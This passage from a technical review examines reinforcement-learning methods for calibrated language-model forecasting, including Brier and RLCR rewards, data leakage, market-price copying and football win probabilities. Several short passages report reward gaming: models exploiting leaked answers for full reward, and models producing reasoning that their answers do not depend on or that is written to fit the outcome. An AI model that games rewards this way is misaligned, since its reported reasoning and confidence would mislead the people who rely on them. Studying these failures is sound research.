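which is 0 for a forecast of 0.5 and 100 for certainty in the right outcome. Training raised the model's average from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general models tested. Always stating 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had ended in "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. In terms of x, the geometric mean rose from 0.65 to 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the constant forecast.

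A copy of the model trained without the research and the scenario tools gained 3 points, compared with 7 for the copy that had them, and never reached the score that copy had before training. This makes sense if much of forecasting skill lies in weighing evidence. A model with little evidence can learn to lower its confidence, but it has less basis for giving different questions different probabilities. The published scores don't separate calibration from resolution, so they can't confirm this explanation.

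The trained model's errors also differed from those of other models. The best combination of five forecasts contained two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Jeen and Aitchison appear to have chosen this combination using the test questions themselves, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

A larger worry is that the training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, while the test questions come from the spring of 2025. Training therefore included research and outcomes from after the test questions were asked, and the model could have learned facts that no forecaster had at the time. The write-up describes no safeguard against this. A model can't learn much history from ten thousand yes/no outcomes, but Turtel and colleagues saw that a model can readily memorise outcomes, so they placed all their test questions after the training period.

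### Searching during training

In both experiments, the model received evidence that had been gathered before training began. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model gather its own evidence, so that the reward could also shape how it searches. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time, on 2,113 Polymarket questions. For each question, the model had up to ten turns in which it could make three web searches, read pages and look up financial data before submitting a probability.

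Live search makes leakage much harder to prevent, because today's web contains the answers. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, discarded pages with dates after the forecast date, and had Claude Haiku check each remaining result for hints of the outcome. The events also took place after the base model was released, and the test questions resolved after all the training questions.

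The reward was 1 minus the Brier score, or 0.55 if the model failed to submit a forecast. A forecast of 0.5 would earn 0.75 whatever the outcome, so submitting one was always better than submitting nothing. The share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast rose from 79% to nearly 100%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

Like every other model in the comparison, it had poor accuracy. The table gives Brier scores on all 265 test questions and on the 104 with market prices between 0.30 and 0.70. As in Turtel and colleagues' test, a missing forecast counts as 0.5.

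| Forecaster | All test questions | Uncertain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen model | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Polymarket price | 0.189 | 0.232 |

Afifi and colleagues emphasise that their model finished ahead of all four frontier models they tested, at about 5% of the cost of Claude Opus 4.5. But a difference of 0.002 on 265 questions is negligible, and a program that never answered would have beaten every one of these models. The researchers deliberately made the questions hard by excluding any with a price below 0.10 or above 0.90, but the market still scored much better than 0.25 on them.

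Miscalibration explains only part of this. An ECE of 0.128 adds at least 0.128², or 0.016, to the Brier score. Subtracting 0.016 would lower the trained model's score to 0.238, which is slightly better than always stating 0.5 but still much worse than the market's score.

The paper's subtitle is "Learning to Forecast by Learning to Search", and the model did search differently after training. It made 2.25 search attempts per question instead of 3.8, and repeated fewer searches that had returned nothing. But the calibration gain doesn't seem to depend on this, because ECE fell by more in a run without search or market prices, from 0.170 to 0.103. The model apparently learned from the Brier reward to moderate its probabilities whether or not it could search.

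One of the published transcripts shows how much a forecast can depend on a single search result. The question was whether Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026, and the model had to answer as of June 11. Its first searches returned old material, such as reports of Trump's 2018 withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal, and over several turns its estimate fell from 0.15 to 0.08. Then it found an April 2026 article about negotiations already under way and raised its estimate to 0.75. After noticing that the talks ran through mediators and that the question required Trump to be physically present, it submitted 0.20. No meeting took place. Claude Opus 4.5 had stated 0.35 on the same question, and the market price was 0.11.

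### Copying the market price

Afifi and colleagues hid the market price from the models in their main comparison, and this affected the scores more than the training did. With the price available, the models' Brier scores were all between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189, and none reliably beat it. Hiding the price raised the frontier models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075 and the scores of the two Qwen models, one trained and one untrained, by about 0.04. A ranking can therefore reverse depending on which models see the price.

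If the market price is the best estimate available to a model, repeating it is the honest report and has the highest expected reward under a proper scoring rule. The resulting probability may be very well calibrated, but it reflects the traders' judgment rather than the model's, and copying will be of little use on a question that has no market.

ForecastBench shows how much a model's score can depend on seeing the market price. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, takes half of its questions from prediction platforms and includes their market prices in the prompts. It also runs its own baseline models without the prices. Dominus compared the two sets of results on the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always stating 0.5 scores 50. The median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the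 models lost accuracy by adjusting it.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells forecasts by skilled humans, but the figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Such a close match does not prove copying, as Dominus notes. Many of the benchmark's outside entrants don't publish what information their systems received, and two good forecasters would often agree.

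### Trained forecasters against markets and experts

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The human forecasts date from 2024 and cover different questions from most of the AI forecasts, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

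Metaculus has humans and bots forecast the same questions at the same time, before anyone knows the outcomes, which rules out leakage. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, gives the latest comparison. The table shows the average score per question of a team of the best bots against a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

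| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far from significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so either side could still have a moderate advantage. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

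Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price on the day the forecasts were due and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price without that correction. The test was hard because the price in the prompt was ten days older than the price used for comparison. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than a forecaster who copied it.

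We can learn little from these results about reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule, because most of the leading systems don't seem to rely on it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes the typical system as a general model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Cassi's system combines several models in this way. Torchcast, which had the top three entries on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July, combines models it trained itself with commercial ones.

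Mantic's bot has also done well in live tournaments. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that it was fifth in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup on August 20, while the competition was still running. But Mantic was already beating most professionals in the autumn of 2025 with models it had not fine-tuned, and *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions that its later results may not have come from the trained model either.

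The clearest live result for a trained model is from Foresight-32B, which Turtel's company, Lightning Rod Labs, trained on the outcomes of past questions. According to the Metaculus synthesis, it ranked first in the sports section of ProphetArena, a live forecasting benchmark. On a separate set of Metaculus questions, it had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.211 for a prompted Qwen model about seven times its size.

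## OpenForecaster: open-ended questions made from news

People write prediction-market questions by hand, which limits how many there are. Most also have only two possible answers, so a model can reason badly and still be right half the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had language models write questions from news articles instead. One question is who will become Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The forecaster has to come up with a name and state the probability that it is right. They named the dataset OpenForesight and trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on it to produce OpenForecaster.

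With free-text answers, the model again chooses what it is rating, so the Brier score alone is no longer a safe reward.

### From articles to questions

The articles came from five outlets, with 44% from Forbes, and were published between June 2023 and April 2025. DeepSeek-V3 wrote up to three questions per article, and Llama 4 Maverick checked them.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Questions written from 248,321 articles | 744,963 |
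| Valid: about the future, with one clear answer in the article | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Leaked answers removed | 150,500 |
| Only short, non-numeric answers kept | 62,279 |
| Only questions that resolve after 1 January 2024 kept | 52,183 |

More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, usually in the background or the rules for settling the question, although the prompt had forbidden this. Maverick rewrote those passages in vaguer terms, which fixed about 90% of the cases. Chandak and colleagues then found the rest by searching for the exact answer and removed those questions.

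They trained Qwen3-8B on three versions of the data to measure the effect of filtering. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting than it was before. Training on 30,000 questions that had gone through leak removal improved it, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more. The unfiltered data probably hurt because a model can earn the full reward on a leaky question by copying the answer and stating a probability near 1, and neither habit helps on questions without leaks.

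A question can still contain hints after the answer is removed. For example, asking which country will face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July implies that some country will. A real forecaster would have to allow for the possibility that no country will, so the model's probabilities here are conditional on such a tariff being imposed.

During training, the prompt also contained up to five passages from news published at least a month before the question resolved. In tests on several models, such passages raised accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a related forecaster trained on the same kind of question. The forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the passages mentioned the correct answer and 26% to 33% when they didn't. Much of its skill therefore seems to be picking the right candidate from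 the news, though questions whose answers are already in the news may simply be easier.

### An extra point for accuracy

Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards. In the table, q is the stated probability and p is the true chance that the answer is correct.

| Reward | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Expected reward if q = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | p |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | p² |
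| RLCR + accuracy | 2 − (1 − q)² | −q² | p + p² |

They call the RLCR reward a "Brier score", with higher being better. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so honesty remains the best policy, as Damani and colleagues proved for RLCR. The expected reward becomes

p + 2pq − q² = p + p² − (q − p)².

The extra point matters on hard questions. Suppose the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, and the model can instead answer "Unknown" with a probability of 0, for a reward of 0. If it guesses and states 5%, its expected reward is 0.0025 under RLCR and 0.0525 with the extra point. The RLCR margin is so small that slight overconfidence makes "Unknown" the better answer. For a guess with probability p of being right and stated probability q, the expected RLCR reward is p² − (q − p)², which is negative whenever q is more than twice p. If the model states 0.15 for its 5% guess, its expected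 reward is −0.0075 under RLCR and 0.0425 with the extra point. With the extra point, guessing remains better than "Unknown" until the stated probability reaches about 0.28.

A model that starts out overconfident may therefore learn to say "Unknown" before it learns to state low enough probabilities. Once it stops guessing, it no longer finds the occasional right answer that training could reinforce. After RLCR training, the model answered "Unknown" with a probability near 0 in about 40% of samples. With the extra point, it did so in about 4%, its accuracy on the validation questions was higher, and its RLCR score was about the same. Rewarding accuracy alone left the average RLCR score below 0, which is worse than answering "Unknown" every time.

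Halving a reward doesn't change which behaviour it favours, so the new reward is equivalent to 1 for a correct answer, minus half the usual Brier penalty. Tan and colleagues instead doubled the penalty, which led to refusals.

The final model trained on all 52,183 news questions, scored with the extra point, and on 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus, scored with the plain Brier penalty. It made five passes through the data, and Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between shuffled and chronological order. Turtel and colleagues had allowed only one pass because their model memorised outcomes.

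### Results against larger models

The main test has 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from five outlets that supplied no training articles. OpenForecaster answered 33% of them correctly, more than Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times its size, but slightly less than the other large models in the comparison. On the RLCR score it beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. With so few questions, the margin of error on accuracy is about 5 points, so small differences in rank mean little.

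Training improved the model's accuracy as well as lowering its confidence. On 207 validation questions from the Guardian, the published breakdown by question type implies that accuracy rose from about 36% to 43%. Accuracy on questions beginning with "what" rose from 15% to 29%, while accuracy on sports questions didn't improve.

Chandak and colleagues also used 86 questions from FutureX, an outside forecasting benchmark with yes/no and multiple-choice questions. OpenForecaster had the highest accuracy by a wide margin, and its RLCR score was close to the best. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, it did better than DeepSeek-R1 but clearly worse than gpt-oss-120b.

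An outside test of the method was less favourable. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the OpenForecaster recipe to GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, as a baseline for their own method. They tested on Forecast-Dojo, which uses Polymarket events, and on 343 newer FutureX questions. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

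| GLM-4.5-Air | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| Before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| OpenForecaster recipe | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |

On Forecast-Dojo, the recipe left the model's probabilities barely better than an equal split. The margins of error are around 0.045, so the true effect could be zero on both tests. Ye and colleagues attribute the weak result to the fixed news passages used in training. In their test the model had to search for itself, and after OpenForecaster training it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4. AlphaBet trains the model to search and has it forecast each event from several dates. Another possible cause is that the OpenForecaster recipe trains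 a probability for one answer and gives little practice in dividing the remaining probability among the alternatives.

### Consistency of long-range forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2028, but we can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its not happening, at least one of those numbers must be wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) devised ten such checks and two ways to measure violations.

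The arbitrage metric treats the forecasts as prices and finds the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For an event with forecast a and its opposite with forecast b, it is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This is 0 when a and b sum to 1, and about 0.01 for 0.5 and 0.6. The frequentist metric is based on a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the world many times and counts outcomes. It measures how many standard deviations the model's forecasts are from those counts, scaled so that the number of simulations doesn't matter.

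Chandak and colleagues ran the checks on questions that resolve by 2028, without any news passages. The last two columns show how the average violation changed from Qwen3-8B to OpenForecaster, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Check | What must hold | Forecasts that fail | Arbitrage | Frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite sum to 1 | Rain 0.5, no rain 0.6 | +46% | +37% |
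| Paraphrase | Rewording changes nothing | "Rain" 0.5, "rainfall" 0.6 | −33% | −17% |
| Consequence | An event is no likelier than what it implies | Heavy rain 0.5, rain 0.4 | −67% | −39% |
| And | "Both" is no likelier than either event, and no less likely than their sum minus 1 | Rain 0.5, wind 0.4, both 0.45 | −75% | −42% |
| Or | "At least one" is no less likely than either event, and no likelier than their sum | Rain 0.5, wind 0.4, at least one 0.45 | −12% | +28% |
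| AndOr | Two events sum to "both" plus "at least one" | Rain 0.5, wind 0.4, both 0.2, at least one 0.6 | −25% | −9% |
| But | "At least one" equals the first event plus "the second without the first" | Rain 0.5, wind without rain 0.2, at least one 0.6 | −31% | −14% |
| Cond | "Both" equals the first event times the second given the first | Rain 0.5, wind if it rains 0.6, both 0.4 | −15% | −2% |
| CondCond | The same rule for three events | Rain 0.5, wind if it rains 0.6, ferry cancelled if both 0.5, all three 0.3 | −3% | +1% |
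| ExpEvidence | An event equals its average over whether another event happens | Wind 0.5, rain if windy 0.8, rain if calm 0.2, rain 0.6 | −18% | −19% |
| Average violation | | | −15% | −4% |

The main text of Chandak and colleagues' paper gives overall improvements of 44% on arbitrage and 19% on the frequentist metric. The paper's detailed results, shown in the table, average only 15% and 4%, and the team's blog post, *OpenForecaster*, also gives these lower figures.

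The average arbitrage violation on negation rose from 0.043 to 0.063, which counts against the claim of a general skill because negation is the simplest check. A model would get 0.063 by giving about 0.38 to both an event and its opposite, or about 0.62 to both. If training had taught the model to state lower numbers whatever the question, we would expect the two probabilities to sum to less than 1. But the metric doesn't distinguish sums below 1 from sums above 1, so the published results can't show whether this happened.

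A model can also be consistent without being accurate. One that answers 0.5 to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and ExpEvidence checks. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters built on eight language models and found that inconsistency on the Cond and CondCond checks correlated most strongly with poor Brier scores (0.69 to 0.92). OpenForecaster hardly improved on those two checks by the frequentist metric. It improved most on And, where the correlations were 0.54 to 0.72. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrected its own inconsistencies, but its accuracy did not reliably improve.

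### Better self-assessment or lower confidence?

OpenForecaster was also better calibrated than Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), three tests that don't involve forecasting. Chandak and colleagues suggest that developers could use this improved calibration to reduce false answers, for instance by substituting "I do not know" for any answer with a probability below 0.1.

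As the comparison of RLCR with a constant report showed, calibration could improve just as much if the model had only learned from hard news questions to be less confident in general. Its stated probabilities would then be no more useful for deciding which answers to replace.

Reporting AUROC on each test before and after training would distinguish the two explanations, since only better self-assessment would raise it. Researchers could also fit one curve that lowers Qwen3-8B's stated probabilities on forecasting questions, then apply the same curve to the probabilities it states on the three other tests. If the corrected probabilities had Brier scores as good as OpenForecaster's, there would be little reason to think that self-assessment had transferred.

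For forecasting itself, we can make a rough check from the published figures. The average RLCR score equals accuracy minus the ordinary Brier score, so subtracting the score from accuracy gives the Brier score, which we can compare with that of reporting the same probability for every question. Chandak and colleagues report both numbers for a smaller experiment, in which they trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 news questions and tested it on the Guardian set.

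| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | RLCR score | Brier score | Brier score of a constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.3% | −0.009 | 0.202 | 0.156 |
| After training | 22.4% | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.174 |

Before training, the model would have scored better by stating 0.193 every time. After training, it clearly beat that constant, so its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar result. On 965 held-out questions, the version trained with the Brier score had the best AUROC and the best Brier score.

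Ye and colleagues came closest to separating the two effects. They gave the untrained GLM-4.5-Air and their AlphaBet version the same articles, and AlphaBet's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Without articles, AlphaBet was still better by 0.035. It scored 0.765, about the same as giving every option equal probability, while the untrained model scored 0.801, which is worse. More than half of the gain could therefore come from learning not to be confident without evidence, and the rest from reading the evidence better.

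It is less clear whether this ability carries over to unfamiliar questions. Sarfati and colleagues studied a related forecaster, mainly to train probes on it. Its stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.76 on ordinary test questions but only 0.59 on a set made from Al Jazeera articles.

Transfer failed between the two kinds of forecasting question. When Chandak and colleagues trained only on news questions, the model got no better at yes/no questions from Metaculus. When they trained only on yes/no questions, its RLCR score on news questions rose from −0.009 to just 0.004. If the model had learned a general sense of how likely events are, it should have transferred more easily from news questions to yes/no forecasting than to graduate science. On SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, as on the news questions, the model picks an answer and then rates its own chance of being right, which it doesn't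 do in yes/no forecasting. Training may have improved its scores on those benchmarks by teaching it a habit tied to that format.

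## Win probabilities in football: learning a chance from single outcomes

The question of who will become Ukraine's next prime minister comes up once, so nobody can check a forecast of 0.3 against how often such things happen. Sport comes closer to allowing this check, because when a football team leads by three points with ten minutes left, many earlier teams have been in nearly the same position. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to estimate a team's chance of winning during games in the NFL, the top professional league in American football. They used the betting market as a reference.

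As with market questions, the model cannot raise its reward by failing on purpose. Training still failed when Singh and colleagues scored each forecast against the result of its game. They attribute this to the noise in a single result and to updates that damaged the model's written reasoning.

### How little one game reveals

Suppose a team's true chance of winning is 0.7. The table compares the Brier penalties for reporting 0.7 and 0.8.

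| Report | Team wins (70%) | Team loses (30%) | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Extra penalty for 0.8 | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.01 |

The wrong report gets the better score in 70% of games. Its extra penalty averages 0.01, but the standard deviation from game to game is about 0.09. In general, a report that is off by d costs d² on average, with a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)). For the average cost to be twice its standard error, the number of outcomes has to be

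16p(1 − p)/d².

That is 336 outcomes for an error of 0.1 and 8,400 for an error of 0.02.

These outcomes have to come from different games, because all the plays in a game share one result. *Analytics, have some humility* (2023) uses a dataset with 229,635 first-down plays but only 4,101 games. Brill, Yurko and Wyner measured how much this matters in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (2024). They invented a simple version of football in which the ball moves one step left or right at random and the exact chance of winning can be calculated. They then simulated 4,101 games of 56 plays each and fitted a standard machine-learning model to the results. The model was as accurate as one fitted to about 128,000 plays with independent results, 56% of the actual number. With half as many games, the figure fell to 31%. They expect a greater loss in real football, which has far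 more situations.

A model can still learn from noisy single outcomes, because the noise averages out over enough questions. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, trained gpt-oss-120b with a log-score reward on 4,972 questions about whether a disruption index would jump the following month, each with a single outcome. On later questions, the model's Brier score fell from 0.143 to 0.079. It had learned to tell risky months from safe ones, since always stating the historical rate would have scored 0.095, and even a constant set to the test period's own rate would have scored 0.093.

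But training on a limited number of outcomes can leave a model far from the ideal forecast. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compared five proper scoring rules using the same model, data and number of training steps. All five rules have the same ideal forecast, but the trained models differed. The Brier score gave the highest AUROC, while the log score gave the lowest ECE.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tried to isolate the effect of noise by training three copies of a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded the first copy for getting close to the right answer. For the second, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance and drew a random result, so a problem with the answer 40 had a target of 100 with probability 0.4 and a target of 0 otherwise. Answering 40 still earned the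 highest reward on average. The third copy got a reward only for using the right format. The first copy gave the right answer about 75% of the time, the second 65% and the third 67.5%, so training on random results was no better than training with no information about the answers.

The experiment probably overstates the harm from noise. Levy used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and this pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1 when the target is a single outcome. Levy acknowledged in a note added in October 2026 that this problem weakens the results.

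### Rewarding closeness to a past win rate

Singh and colleagues first addressed the problem by replacing the result of the game with a win rate, the share of past teams in similar situations that went on to win. If 68 of 100 such teams won, the squared penalty for a forecast q becomes (q − 0.68)², so a forecast of 0.7 gets a smaller penalty than 0.8 whoever wins the current game.

The win rate contains no more information than the 100 results behind it. Averaged over those games, the ordinary Brier penalty for a forecast q is

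(q − 0.68)² + 0.68 × 0.32.

The last term doesn't depend on q, so both targets favour the same forecast. With win rates, the averaging happens before training instead of over many noisy updates. Using win rates would also fix the bias from GRPO's division, because the forecast nearest the win rate always gets the most credit. An improvement under an algorithm that divides would therefore not prove that noise had been the problem.

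Ma and colleagues used a similar idea in DCPO, where part of the target is the model's success rate over eight attempts at the same question. Averaging eight attempts cuts the variance to an eighth of a single attempt's. A football game is played only once, so a win rate has to pool different games, and someone has to decide which are similar.

Each group must be broad enough to contain many games but narrow enough not to hide real differences. *Estimating an NBA player's impact on his team's chances of winning* (2016) reports that, in seven seasons of data, the raw win rates implied that a home team trailing by 18 points after five minutes would always win. Presumably, very few games had included that situation. Even a win rate from 100 games has a standard error of about 0.05. Xu and colleagues warn that such sampling noise remains when researchers group similar situations. Further training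 on the same table won't remove it, because the errors in the table stay the same.

The remedy also changes which forecast scores best. Suppose the table gives 0.68, but the prompt includes news of an injury to the quarterback that lowers the true chance to 0.55. A model that reports 0.55 receives a penalty of 0.017, while one that repeats 0.68 receives none. If the target were the game's result, the penalty for 0.68 would be 0.017 higher on average than the penalty for 0.55. The new reward is therefore a proper score for predicting the table's entry, but it is a proper score for predicting the game only if the table accounts for everything relevant that the model knows.

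Ma and colleagues found a similar loss. When they trained confidence only on the group's success rate, and not on the correctness of each response, average ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.209. A model can't learn from a group average which of its answers to the same question are wrong.

Levy tried a different substitute, the current price on Polymarket. After training, the forecasts of a 1.5-billion-parameter model were closer to the prices than those of the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prices can reflect an injury that a table leaves out, but they also contain errors. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found systematic biases in 23 million sports trades on Kalshi, a large American prediction market.

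### Damage to the written reasoning

The second failure arises because the reward for the forecast also trains the reasoning that led to it, as in RLCR. If a team with a 0.3 chance wins, the update reinforces whatever reasoning led to the highest forecasts for that team, even if that reasoning got the score wrong. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that a lucky guess may be correct and a well-supported forecast wrong. Xu and colleagues warn that a model may learn to write explanations that fit the outcome instead of reasoning from the evidence available beforehand.

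Even if such accidents cancel out over many games, the reward scores only the stated probability, so the probability need not follow from the reasoning.

This can happen even when the answers involve no chance. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. To test whether the model used its reasoning, they cut the reasoning short at different points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. This change shrank during training for 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle. For 18 kinds it ended close to zero, which means the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason.

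They also removed the answer from the reasoning and asked a second model to work out the answer from what remained, once with the question and once without it. Agreement between the two attempts suggests that the reasoning was complete enough to follow, and it fell on 17 tasks. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

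The supply-chain study seems to suggest the opposite. After training on single outcomes, the share of responses that started from a base rate rose from 9% to 50%, and the share that used an explicit forecasting model rose from 25% to 96%. An automated evaluator judged what the language model wrote, so these figures don't establish that its forecasts depended on the reasoning in its responses.

Singh and colleagues' second remedy was to exclude the reasoning tokens from the gradient, which they did in two ways. In direct prediction, the model gives a probability without writing any reasoning. With a gradient mask, it still reasons, but only the forecast tokens get credit. They report that with masking, the forecast still followed from the reasoning, whereas ordinary training corrupted the reasoning.

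DCPO also separates the two parts, but its reasoning tokens still get credit for a correct answer. In the football model, the reasoning tokens get no credit, so the reward directly trains the model only to draw a better number from the reasoning it already produces. The reasoning could still change indirectly, because it uses the same parameters as the forecast.

### Results against the market and a table

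With the win-rate reward and direct prediction, the 7-billion-parameter model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model that had no training on the task. Training used no human labelling or supervised fine-tuning, although the win rates come from recorded results.

The trained model, the frontier model and a tabular estimator (a conventional statistical estimate made from the same game data) all had the same Brier score, and the market did slightly better. The frontier model must therefore have made up for its worse calibration with slightly better resolution. The difference in resolution may be tiny, since a calibration error of 0.03 on every forecast adds only 0.0009 to the score.

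Singh and colleagues attribute the market's lead to live information that the other forecasters didn't have. This is plausible because three different methods got the same score from the same inputs. But all three could have missed the same pattern in those inputs. A more direct test would be to give the model the missing information and check whether the gap closes.

### More than a table of frequencies

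We would expect these results if the model had simply learned the table of win rates. Very simple methods can also be well calibrated, so good calibration isn't evidence against this. *iWinRNFL* (2017) describes a simple statistical model of NFL games that was as well calibrated as more complex ones, including a neural network. In cricket, *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (2026) found that a formula with one input stayed better calibrated across eras than a model that calculates the chance of winning ball by ball.

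A stricter test is based on how forecasts change during a game. A forecaster that expects its next forecast to be higher should raise its current one. A table that records the score but not which team has the ball can be calibrated at every moment and still fail this test, because its forecast for a team will tend to rise when that team is about to score. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) proves that researchers can test the calibration of such a sequence of forecasts from its revisions alone.

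*Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts* (2026) examines how high the losing team's forecast win probability rose during the game. Every winner reaches 90%, because its forecast ends at 100%. If the losing team also reaches 90% in a fraction x of games, losers make up x/(1 + x) of the teams that reach it. With accurate forecasts, a tenth of those teams should lose, so x should be about 11%, or a little less if the forecasts move in jumps. ESPN's forecasts broadly matched such benchmarks for NFL games but not for basketball. A sufficiently detailed table of frequencies would also pass, so the test can expose a poor forecaster but can't show that a good one has learned more than frequencies.

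Better evidence would come from games that share an entry in the table. The table gives these games the same probability, so its AUROC among them is 0.5. If the model's forecasts separated winners from losers within such a group, the model would be using information the table lacks. Researchers would need more than 300 games to detect a difference between teams with a 0.75 chance of winning and teams with a 0.65 chance.

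Changing the rules would be another way to find out. In Brill and colleagues' simplified football, suppose the score is tied, one play remains and the ball is one step from a touchdown. The team scores and wins half the time. Otherwise the game stays tied and a coin flip decides the winner, so the team's chance of winning is 0.75. Adding a rule to the prompt that a tie counts as a loss lowers that chance to 0.5. A model that works out the chance under the new rule should answer 0.5, while one that has only memorised win rates from the old games would still answer 0.75.

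## What calibration training changes inside a model

Researchers can look for evidence of what a model learned by comparing its internal activations before and after calibration training. Good scores alone could not show whether the football model had learned more than a table of frequencies. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that they trained on factual questions with GRPO and the RLCR reward. They concluded that training had sharpened a signal the model already had.

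### How the answers changed

| Llama 3 8B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.869 | 0.403 |
| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Share of errors with confidence above 0.7 | 88.6% | 3.9% |

After training, the model gave about as many wrong answers as before, but it rarely stated high confidence in them. Its confidence was 0.1 or less for about a third of the wrong answers, between 0.1 and 0.3 for another third, and between 0.5 and 0.7 for most of the rest.

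If the starting ECE covers the same answers as the other figures, it must be too low, because ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which was 0.52. In a separate comparison on 500 questions, Guo and colleagues report an ECE of 0.647 before training and 0.133 after.

If the model had reported its new accuracy as its confidence on every question, its Brier score would have been 0.230. As with RLCR on HotpotQA, about four-fifths of the improvement could therefore come from lowering confidence overall. The rest reflects better separation of right answers from wrong ones.

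The final ECE of 0.049 also understates the error on individual datasets, because overconfidence on some cancels out underconfidence on others. The published averages imply that the trained model was overconfident by 0.16 on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it was right 28% of the time, and underconfident by 0.21 on TriviaQA, where it was right 68% of the time. When measured separately on each of the five datasets, ECE averaged about 0.12.

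### Three comparisons with the original model
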